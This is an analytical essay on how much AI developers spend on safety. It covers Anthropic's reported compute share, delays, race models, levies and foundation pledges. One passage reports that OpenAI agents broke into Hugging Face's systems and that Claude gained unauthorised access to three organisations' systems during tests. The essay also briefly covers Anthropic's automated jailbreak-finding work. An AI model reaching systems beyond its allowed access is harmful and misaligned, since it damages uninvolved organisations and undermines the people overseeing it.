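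Soni's reading, that 12% of AI-driven research compute went to safety, is very probably right. IT之家, Business Today and the Israeli business newspaper Globes (*אנתרופיק מציגה*) all give it too. They don't seem to have simply copied Soni's Reuters story, because Globes gives the exact dates of the sample week and IT之家 mentions the missing classifiers, and neither detail is in that story. Ghaffary, writing for Bloomberg, reported a share of 6 to 12% "depending on the type of research being done", which also fits. Only EconoTimes reports that 12% of research compute was AI-driven, an easy mistake to make by swapping two phrases.

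The 12% therefore covers only Anthropic's AI-driven research, while the 6% covers all of its research, so "6 to 12%" is not a range of uncertainty around the company's total. The two figures also imply that AI-driven research used at most about half of the research compute that week, because otherwise its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total.

### A rough figure in dollars

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). If an estimated $5.93 billion of that, about two-thirds, went on compute that wasn't serving customers, 6% of that portion would be about $356 million. Anthropic has not published this last figure, which is calculated from the estimate.

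The result depends on the two-thirds estimate, but an error there can't make it wildly wrong, because Tom's Hardware reported from the prospectus that most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. The safety share would be about $269 million if research accounted for only half of the $8.95 billion, and about $537 million if it accounted for all of it.

The $356 million is about 2% of Anthropic's revenue in those six months and about half of its $693 million operating loss. That figure covers only chips, and adding safety researchers' salaries, the classifiers and part of the shared work would raise it, perhaps by a lot.

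The weaker assumption is that one week is representative of six months. The week of 13–20 July falls after the first half of the year, which ended on 30 June. Research compute also rises and falls with large training runs. If safety researchers use 6 units out of 100 and a new training run adds 50 units to the total, safety's share drops to 4% even though safety researchers still have the same amount of compute. The share could rise shortly before a release, when a company tests a finished model heavily. Anthropic also chose which week to report. An average of 4% over the half-year would lower the estimate to about $237 million, while 8% would raise it to about $474 million.

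Multiplying by chip costs adds another error, because the 6% is a share of compute, and a unit of compute doesn't always cost the same. If safety researchers tend to get older chips, as the New Yorker reported of the Superalignment team, their 6% of compute may account for less than 6% of chip costs.

Anthropic's share filing doesn't appear to give a safety figure that could replace this estimate, and it doesn't show how the company divides its compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the filing closely and picked out ten main points, including the company's cash, its compute contracts and who controls it, but none of them is a safety budget. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) counted about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main text, against 48 pages on the business itself. But risk factors exist to warn investors, and a long list of them is compatible with almost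 any level of safety spending.

The lack of a figure isn't good evidence that spending is low, though. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he's right, Anthropic had a reason to say little about safety spending in the filing, however much it spent.

### Counting publications

Publications are a second measure, which outsiders can check without seeing a company's accounts. An analysis from January 2026 covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The analyst gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models and asked how likely the work was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company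 to estimate how the share of its publications about safety had changed over time.

Safety's share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind. It clearly fell at Anthropic, which surprised the analyst because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so the results don't support ranking the companies.

This method can overstate or understate the effort that companies put into safety. Companies keep much of their capability research secret and publish safety research more freely, so the method probably overstates safety's share at all of them. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look smaller. The analysis missed a separate Anthropic blog where many of the company's alignment papers appear. The apparent fall at Anthropic may partly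 reflect that omission, or the company having more products to write about.

The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over about ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post in a typical year would change that year's share by about 17 percentage points. The method also gives a two-year project the same weight as a minor update.

This analysis shows that all three companies pay people to do safety research and let them publish it, which is some evidence against the claim that safety work is only for show. But it can't confirm or contradict Anthropic's 6% figure, because it counts a paper that took three people a month the same as one that used thousands of chips.

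### Pauses, delays and reassigned staff

In 2026, developers paused or delayed some training for safety reasons, a sacrifice that would not appear in any measurement of safety compute. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, which also pushes back every later stage.

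Anthropic appears to have disclosed the same delay twice. Its share filing of 26 October mentioned a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei's essay of 30 November described a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post in the newsletter Tech Trenches, also treats these as one delay described to two audiences.

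The cost of a delay like this is hard to estimate. Chips that aren't pretraining a model can serve waiting customers or run other experiments, so the company mainly loses ground to its rivals. Amodei has written that Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, that delay probably cost Anthropic more than the chips its safety researchers used in the same months, but nobody can calculate the amount.

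Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm the delay. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products on time, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and the delay was probably real, but outsiders cannot verify how long or how important it was.

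The motive for protecting model weights is also mixed. Stolen weights could help someone misuse a powerful model, but they are also the most valuable thing Anthropic owns, and a company with no interest in safety would still want to protect them. Anthropic's motive for reportedly moving roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy is mixed as well. Taking them off other projects is expensive, but customers pay for reliability and privacy, and much of that work would count as capability, or as neither capability nor safety, under the rule Anthropic used for its compute.

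Anthropic has also adopted a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. By the company's own measure, Claude already leads about a quarter of its AI research, so the rule could slow the company down a little, though its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability, as it did for the 6% figure.

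Amodei gave a longer list of costly choices in reply to Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over its draft of an AI bill. The list includes very aggressive filtering of biological content, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the contribution of 5% of Anthropic's shares to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of them. Most of the choices also involved giving up sales rather than spending money on research, so they may reduce risk but don't give safety researchers more chips.

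A smaller commitment is better documented. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. Anthropic had started with only "moderate confidence", so it probably didn't choose the target because it was easy.

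Anthropic wrote that goal, ran the comparison and judged the result, so the assessment was not independent. But the goal specified a result and a date, which makes it much easier to assess than a promise to "prioritise" research. Meeting it is almost no evidence of how much Anthropic spent, since a good team might have done it cheaply, but that matters little to anyone who cares more about safety than budgets.

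### What other developers publish

OpenAI has begun to publish more about its models, but not how much it spends on safety. On 16 September 2026 it said it would regularly report unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems, and it disclosed six cases, according to Soni. By late November it had also published figures on how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. OpenAI proposed it as a way to track the pace of AI progress and asked other companies to publish theirs. The incident reports help outsiders see what has gone wrong, and the perplexity figures help them see how fast the models are improving, but neither shows whether a company gives its safety researchers 1% of its compute or 20%.

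Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish anything comparable to Anthropic's 6%. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that AI labs should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to make sure their models are safe, but that statement gives no information about what Meta spends. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that companies start making regular compute disclosures.

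Independent analysts can't fill the gap from financial data. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai has no category for safety, presumably because its sources don't have one either. So there is no way to say whether 6% is high or low for the industry. Anthropic concedes that labs have no standard way to measure this.

### A measurement is not a promise

Anthropic chose the week, wrote the rule and classified the work itself, and the outside evaluators it plans to bring in had not checked the figures when it published them. Still, it could have counted the shared work and the classifiers as safety and reported more than 6%, and few readers would have objected. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, though Anthropic may still have made mistakes in sorting thousands of experiments.

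The 6% figure is decent evidence that Anthropic funds a substantial amount of safety research from its general research budget. It isn't evidence that Anthropic keeps its promises, because the company never promised 6% and could cut the share to 3% next year without breaking a commitment. OpenAI did make a specific promise, of 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and may have broken it while still spending large sums on safety in general.

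The two percentages also don't show which company does more, because a smaller share of a larger total can be more compute. If OpenAI had put 6% of its research compute into safety at the end of 2025, that would have been about 0.057 gigawatts, assuming research took half of its 1.9 gigawatts. A fifth of all the compute it was running at the end of 2023 was only 0.04 gigawatts.

Anthropic says it will publish these measurements regularly, and a series would be much more informative than measurements from one week in July. The most useful ones would come from weeks when customers want more chips than the company has.

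## The case that voluntary self-funding cannot be relied on

People who distrust voluntary funding argue that every developer is under pressure to cut its safety spending, even if its managers sincerely want to fund it. Product teams want the same chips and people that a safety team needs, and rivals gain when a company diverts them to safety. Much of the benefit of safety work goes to people who will never pay the company for it. The company can also change a promise that becomes expensive. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

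### One pool of chips and staff

The competition for chips is the best-documented part of the argument. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of it. The central constraint is x + s + i = 1, where x, s and i are the shares of compute used for capability research, safety research and serving customers. A company that raises s has to lower x or i. Even if total compute grows so fast that every team gets more chips each month, each team could have more if another had less.

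Anthropic told investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety, as Wang and Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, though, the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so cash probably isn't what holds back its safety teams. Working chips and good researchers are harder to get quickly, and outside evaluators also struggle to hire researchers. The head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, wrote as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that fundraising partly constrains its recruiting, given "the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering".

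### What rivals gain

How much funding safety hurts a company's competitive position depends on where the chips come from. Taking them from customers reduces sales but keeps research on schedule, while taking them from capability research slows the company's progress. Gan models a lab that puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. Cutting capability research to 40.7% and raising safety to 14.3% adds 1.17 months.

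The estimated delay is short because Gan assumes research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so a lab that halves its research compute keeps about 71% of its speed. If that is roughly right, a company several months ahead could nearly triple safety's share and keep most of its lead. If speed instead falls in proportion to compute, the delay would be longer.

Companies may be unwilling to give up even a month. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve AI, and that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes the researcher Geoffrey Irving, who has spoken at length with the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He called all three "very competitive" and said that each thinks the world is safest if he gets there first. But he also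 said that any one lab can slow the others by slowing down itself, in which case rivals would gain less than expected.

Game theory shows how the pressure could work between two firms that would both prefer to be careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple race in which each firm either always develops safely or always develops unsafely. The table gives one firm's average payoff, where p is the chance that an unsafe firm loses everything.

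| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Firm is unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

If p is 30%, an unsafe firm gets about 85 against a safe rival and 48 against an unsafe one, so being unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms then get 48, though they would have got 59 if both had been safe. If p is 70%, a firm does best by copying its rival, so both could end up safe or both unsafe. Safety is the better choice whatever the rival does only when p is above about 92%.

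The researchers chose these payoffs, so the thresholds aren't estimates for the real industry. The game also leaves out firms that stay safe only as long as their rival does, which is roughly what Anthropic is offering to do. It is too optimistic in one respect, because only the unsafe firm suffers when its gamble fails. A real accident could also hurt its rival and everybody else, which would give the firm less reason to avoid one.

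*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a flat-out race. Under some conditions, the firms can slow down without government intervention, and this is more likely when the danger is greater, safety progresses faster or the firms are more patient. However, racing can remain a stable outcome even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. The number of competitors may also matter. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety towards speed.

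There is less evidence outside the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages", but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Companies clearly believe that rivals would gain if they spent more on safety themselves, and they are probably right, but the size of that gain is still an assumption.

### Benefits that go to other people

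Outsiders get much of the benefit of a developer's safety spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing that harm.

A developer's spending on safety also benefits its competitors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, published by Boston 25 News, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A developer that prevents such an incident protects its rivals' sales as well as its own. It also can't fully protect itself, because a careless rival could still cause one.

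Developers point out that customers pay for some safety work, so the argument is strongest for research that no customer would ask for. If the argument is right, developers will spend less on safety than would be good for everyone, even if they spend hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How a sincere promise gives way

A company's debts to a cloud provider are set by contract, but its promise of chips to its own safety team usually isn't, and there may be nobody who could sue if it changed its mind. This difference would matter most in a year of weak revenue. Anthropic has warned that its revenue depends on how much customers use its models while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least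 $518 billion to computing infrastructure, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

If growth stalled, the company would have to pay its cloud providers first, and a cash pledge to safety would be an obvious thing to cut. A compute pledge might survive better, because the company would already be paying for chips that customers no longer wanted, and lending them to safety researchers would cost it very little. A compute pledge is most at risk in a boom, when customers want every chip the company has.

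Companies can clearly revise their promises, but the claim that they generally will once the cost rises is an assumption, supported mainly by OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends letting companies revise their "if-then commitments", in which a developer says what safeguards it will add if tests find a dangerous capability. The science behind these commitments is young and could take decades to mature, so he wants companies to publish rough versions early and improve them, as they do with products. He suggests that critics look at how often a company revises its framework and whether it lists and eventually resolves the open questions.

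This is a good argument for revising procedures but a weaker one for revising budgets. A developer that discovers one of its tests is useless should replace it, but it has rarely also discovered that it should spend less on safety overall.

An agreement among rivals could ease some of the competitive pressure, but the one six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary and, as Gan notes, sets no amount of compute for safety research. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law" in an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

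### Who pays for outside testing

Developers don't pay for all the testing of their own models. The AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, tests leading systems before their release and works with the companies to improve them. It advertises more than £15 million in research grants, and in February 2026 it announced that new partners had brought its Alignment Project, a fund for outside research, to £27 million. The two sums may overlap, and both fund outside research, so neither measures what the public spends on testing companies' models.

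That cost will probably rise. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Testers who give a model too little computing power can underestimate what it can do. A public tester therefore has to buy a lot of computing power or accept it from the company whose model it is testing.

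Whether the public is doing the companies' job for them depends on what government testing achieves. Informing ministers about what new models can do is a proper public task, because a developer can't credibly provide an independent opinion of its own product. But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also praises the institute for helping companies to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use. That help buys the public extra safety if the company's own testers would have missed the flaw, but if they would have found it a week later, it only saves the company money at taxpayers' expense. A developer would be shifting costs to the public if it cut its own testing because the government had started doing it, but there is no good evidence that any developer has done so.

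METR, by contrast, says it has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and companies usually charge for them. METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, so the public also pays for some of its work.

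METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR had not accepted payment from leading developers for running evaluations, but that it was "not immune" to conflicting incentives, including free model access. She was then open to donations from individual lab employees, within limits. METR now rules out all donations from employees of frontier AI companies on its website.

Donors and taxpayers thus pay METR's staff while the companies supply the computing power. METR refuses the companies' money to protect its independence, so this isn't really cost shifting. METR's *Why donate?* lists among its achievements a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because of METR's refusal, donors funded that assessment, though the four companies could easily have afforded it. Free tokens are a smaller problem than fees would be, but METR also uses them for research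 and engineering, so a company could still do it some harm by withdrawing them.

Requiring companies to hire their own evaluators would rightly make them pay for the evaluations. But Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told the Associated Press that such evaluators are vulnerable to undue pressure.

### When tests reached other people's systems

In 2026, AI developers' testing affected organisations that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. According to Transformer, Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but the third party running the test environment had left it connected.

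The organisations carried the risk while the developers were unaware of it. The Anthropic intrusions went unnoticed for months, and Reuters reported that the OpenAI agent had been misbehaving for a week before the company noticed. Anyone who finds an intruder in their systems has to work out what it touched, repair the damage and perhaps warn their customers. There is no public total for what this cost the four organisations or how much the developers reimbursed.

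Better isolation would have cost the developers money, and its absence created work for strangers. Unless the developers reimbursed those strangers, this was a clear case of cost shifting. Public bodies also had to respond, although isolation was not their task. Members of Congress called for hearings, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies. In an article for Transformer, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed liability rules like those for keepers of wild animals, who generally have to pay for the harm their animals do even if they took care.

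### Fixing the amount in advance

The best-known proposal for a fixed share comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. In the version published in *Science* in May 2024, they ask large technology firms and public funding bodies to spend "at least one-third" of their own AI research and development budgets on a list of open research problems and on "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". This purpose is much wider than the one OpenAI named in 2023, since it covers bias and reliability as well as loss of control. The call to allocate a third is not a proposal for a tax, though Bengio and colleagues separately want governments to regulate the most powerful systems.

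The base is the whole AI research budget, including salaries, but compute alone shows how large the change would be. In the first half of 2026, a third of Anthropic's estimated spending on compute that wasn't serving customers would have been about $1.98 billion, compared with about $356 million at the 6% it reported. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, prefers to set the minimum in compute. Gan says the group's plan would require developers to give minimum shares of their compute to customers and to transparent safety research.

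A compulsory levy would take the money out of the company, so its managers could no longer reassign it. Rivals in the same country would also have to pay, which would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of paying. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible charges on data centres, chips, revenue, tokens and unusually high profits, but does not recommend any one of them. The amount raised would depend heavily on what is taxed, as a hypothetical 1% charge on Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 shows.

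| Base | Amount | A 1% charge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $163 million | Raises little from a developer with few sales |
| All compute spending | $8.95 billion | $90 million | Charges safety research too |
| Compute not serving customers (estimate) | $5.93 billion | $59 million | Someone has to separate the workloads |
| Operating profit | A loss of $693 million | Nothing | Misses developers that reinvest heavily |

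A levy on revenue would have to be about 12% to match the cost of a third of Anthropic's research compute. A tax on tokens sold to customers would miss most of the company's compute use. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in those six months went on something other than serving paying customers.

Most current proposals would spend the money on things other than safety. A bill in the US Congress would tax AI tokens to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, wants a levy on the revenue of every company that sells or operates AI models in Europe, including foreign ones. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that the money would go to European culture, and that AI companies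 would get protection from some copyright claims in return. Jones (2025), an economist whom Gan cites, does ask whether a tax on the chips used for AI should fund safety research.

A public research fund with industry contributions would let someone other than the developers choose the projects. If the contributions are voluntary, each contributor decides how much to give, so the fund has no assured income from industry. Britain's Alignment Project has the public part of this design. Its £27 million is roughly a tenth of the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety compute for six months, which is useful to academics but too small to replace what developers spend. A fund could instead receive a levy, as research on gambling harm now does in Britain, although public programmes funded by levies can also run short.

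### Objections to a fixed share or a levy

A minimum share would still let developers choose which projects to fund, so it is compatible with their reasonable argument that they know best where the money is useful. Their researchers see unreleased models and learn about new problems first, while a public fund might spend two years choosing projects that the next model makes obsolete. Gan also tested how much a regulator loses by fixing a share before knowing how well safety research works. In the ten scenarios where safety work didn't advance capability, the fixed share left the probability of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable choice. Those probabilities come from assumptions, so the result gives only some reason to doubt that flexibility is essential.

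The gap was much larger, up to 5.9 points in the main case, when safety work might also advance capability. The same overlap makes relabelling easy, which is the best objection to a fixed share. A company that must spend a third of its research budget on safety can reach the target by finding safety benefits in projects it was already running, and the words "ethical use" would give it plenty of room to do so. Anthropic's 6% relied on best-effort labels for one week, according to Gan, and at the time no regulator was going to penalise the company for a low number. A levy on revenue avoids relabelling when the company pays, but the fund still has to decide which applicants are doing safety work.

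A levy may also favour large firms. Anthropic could easily pay $163 million from its reserves, while a start-up funded by investors might have to lay off researchers to pay a much smaller bill. Altman has publicly worried about how to slow AI development without it feeling like "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leaders shape the rules to suit themselves. Exempting small developers would solve most of this problem. Bengio and colleagues similarly want regulators to focus on the few most powerful systems and spare small, predictable models. Voluntary funding also puts some companies at a disadvantage, because only those that volunteer pay.

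Companies also argue that reputation already disciplines them. Anthropic told investors that building reliable and secure AI is a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it", but Wang and Soni report that it described the returns on its safety investments as unclear in the same document. The pauses and reviews of 2026 suggest that reputation does influence companies after a visible failure. It has less effect on a research budget that outsiders can't see, and a company's reputation also depends partly on its rivals.

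Liability has a similar limit. Anthropic acknowledges that people could sue it over harm its models cause, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to prevent accidents that a court could trace to it and put a price on. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $15 billion. Even if the courts worked perfectly, it would have no financial reason to spend more than $15 billion on removing the risk.

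## Whether money pledged to foundations and outside researchers has been paid

Pledges of money and shares should be easier to check than pledges of compute, because a grant's recipient knows whether it arrived. The two largest pledges come from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and are together worth at least $100 billion on paper. Neither is mainly for safety, and the donors have so far paid out very little of the total.

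The table below is current as of early December 2026. Adding up a column would count some money twice, because the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 plan includes part of its $25 billion and its 2024 grants include money for the first two programmes.

| Date | Promise or grants | Pledged | Approved | Paid | For safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Two rounds, the second over $5 million | Over $5 million in the second round | All |
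| December 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment grants | $10 million | $950,000 traceable to one university | $950,000 | All |
| 2024 | OpenAI nonprofit, all grants | No total | $7.6 million | $7.6 million | At least $1.95 million |
| 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, all grants | $50 million, for communities | About $41 million | About $41 million | Probably under $1 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation, health and AI resilience | $25 billion, no deadline | $100 million for health, over $130 million for resilience nearly final in June | No figure | No figure |
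| February 2026 | OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | No figure | No figure | All |
| March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, all programmes for a year | At least $1 billion | $1 billion, unconfirmed | Several hundred million, unconfirmed | No figure |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares | None reported | None reported | No fixed share |

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants before 2026

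OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and created a for-profit company in 2019. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 the nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions and made $7.6 million in grants.

At least a quarter of the 2024 grant money went to safety work. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for superalignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, a total of $1.95 million. Some of the other grants may also have been for safety.

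The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose more than fivefold in 2025, to about $41 million across more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025. That leaves about half a million dollars for everything else, including safety, or perhaps a million if the total was rounded down. Some money probably did go to safety, because Kindora's grant database page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons* lists the Center for AI Safety as a recipient in both 2024 and 2025. Even so, safety grants seem to have fallen by about half or more in the year the nonprofit became one of the richest in the United States.

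The community fund is also the clearest case of the Foundation keeping a promise. OpenAI promised $50 million in July 2025, Newsday reported, and the Foundation completed that sum with another $9.5 million in grants in the spring of 2026. It promised a further $50 million, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) introduces the 163 recipients it had chosen by 1 October, including a legal aid office in Bakersfield and a jazz workshop in Nashville. These are reasonable things for a charity to fund, but they aren't safety work, and nobody presented them as such.

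### The promise of $1 billion in a year

On 24 March 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes.

Journalists made the Foundation's statement of 24 March 2026 sound firmer than it was. The Foundation said it expected to invest the money over the next year. WTOP News called this a pledge to grant the money, but an expectation is weaker than a pledge, and "invest" could cover more than grants. Observer wrote that the Foundation would invest it "this year", but the 12 months run into 2027. The Foundation later used firmer language itself, referring in the community fund update to its "commitment to invest at least $1 billion". It is fair to hold the Foundation to that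 commitment, but only from late March 2027, when the 12 months end.

TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief of 4 December, says the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months and paid several hundred million dollars, which suggests substantial progress towards its pledge. That period began in early April, which fits Taylor's announcement. The brief appears to take these figures from the Foundation's latest tax filing. But a return for 2025 would not normally cover grants made in 2026, so they may have come from the Foundation's spokesperson, whom the brief also cites. The brief credits another Chinese outlet for the story, so the figures are at least two steps from their source.

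The Foundation's announcements account for about half of the $1 billion. In the table below, the economic figure comes from *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026), and the others come from the Foundation.

| Announced in 2026 | Programme | Amount | Counts towards the $25 billion | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Life sciences | $100 million | Yes | No |
| Spring | Community fund, end of first round | $9.5 million | No | No |
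| May | Economic futures | $250 million | Unclear | No |
| June | AI resilience | Over $130 million | Yes | Partly |
| October | Community fund, second round | $50 million | No | No |

These amounts add up to about $540 million. The other $460 million could easily be in approved grants that haven't been announced, since charities often approve grants well before announcing them. But someone may also have counted programme budgets as approved grants. The two can be hard to tell apart, as with the resilience money. On 1 June, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* described the Foundation as "working to finalize" those grants, so it hadn't quite approved them then, let alone paid them.

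None of the five announcements says how much recipients had received in total. The claim that the Foundation has paid several hundred million dollars is plausible but still needs confirmation from the Foundation or its next tax filing.

### How much of "AI resilience" is safety work

AI resilience is the Foundation's term for helping society cope with more capable AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme. In a June essay, he named four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people.

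Model safety is the area closest to what OpenAI promised in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* defines it as technical work to understand and improve how models behave, including independent testing, deliberate attacks on models to find their weaknesses, and research on how to align and control them. The other areas are harder to classify. Better indoor air cleaning would help as much in a natural pandemic as in one that someone started with an AI system's advice. Research on how chatbots affect children is safety work under a broad definition, but it has little to do with controlling superintelligence.

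In June, the Foundation did not say how it would divide the $130 million between areas. An equal split, used here only as an illustration, would give model safety about $33 million. That would be roughly seventeen times the safety grants identified in 2024, but only about 6% of the $540 million the Foundation has announced this year.

In August 2026 the Foundation was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" for model safety, who would look into possible grants and recommend them to the board. Zaremba and his colleagues could make some grants without this person, and the advertisement mentions existing staff who manage AI resources for grantees. Still, the programme is unlikely to have spent much, since it had yet to hire its first specialist.

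Zaremba defended the wider purpose, writing that OpenAI's early team believed a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment, and that the Foundation now sees alignment as only one part of the problem. He told Heath that even if OpenAI made the safest models possible, that wouldn't solve job losses, and added, "There is no way to align fire". Heath took this as a sign that Zaremba and OpenAI are comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and something society has to withstand.

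Zaremba is right that a perfectly obedient model could still put people out of work or help a criminal. He also points out that AI companies already invest heavily in model safety, which is a decent argument for his approach, because a charity's dollar may achieve more where no company has a reason to pay. But he also wants independent institutions to test models and verify that companies deploy them safely. Companies are badly placed to fund this work, so the same argument would support a large grant programme for those institutions.

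### A promise of $25 billion with no date

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and AI resilience. Two months later it hadn't said how quickly it would grant the money, according to Newsday, and Zaremba wrote only that it would do so "in the years ahead". Because there is no deadline, the Foundation can't be judged late, however slowly it pays. It calls the $25 billion an "initial" commitment, which suggests it will commit more, but it gives no date for that either.

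At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend $25 billion. At a constant pace it would take longer, because part of this year's $1 billion goes to programmes outside the $25 billion. Life sciences and AI resilience make up $230 million of the $540 million announced, or about 43%. If that share held for the full $1 billion, spending the $25 billion would take about 59 years. Counting the economic programme would shorten this to about 28 years, but its status is unclear. Zaremba calls it part of the broader resilience agenda but says the Foundation is developing it separately.

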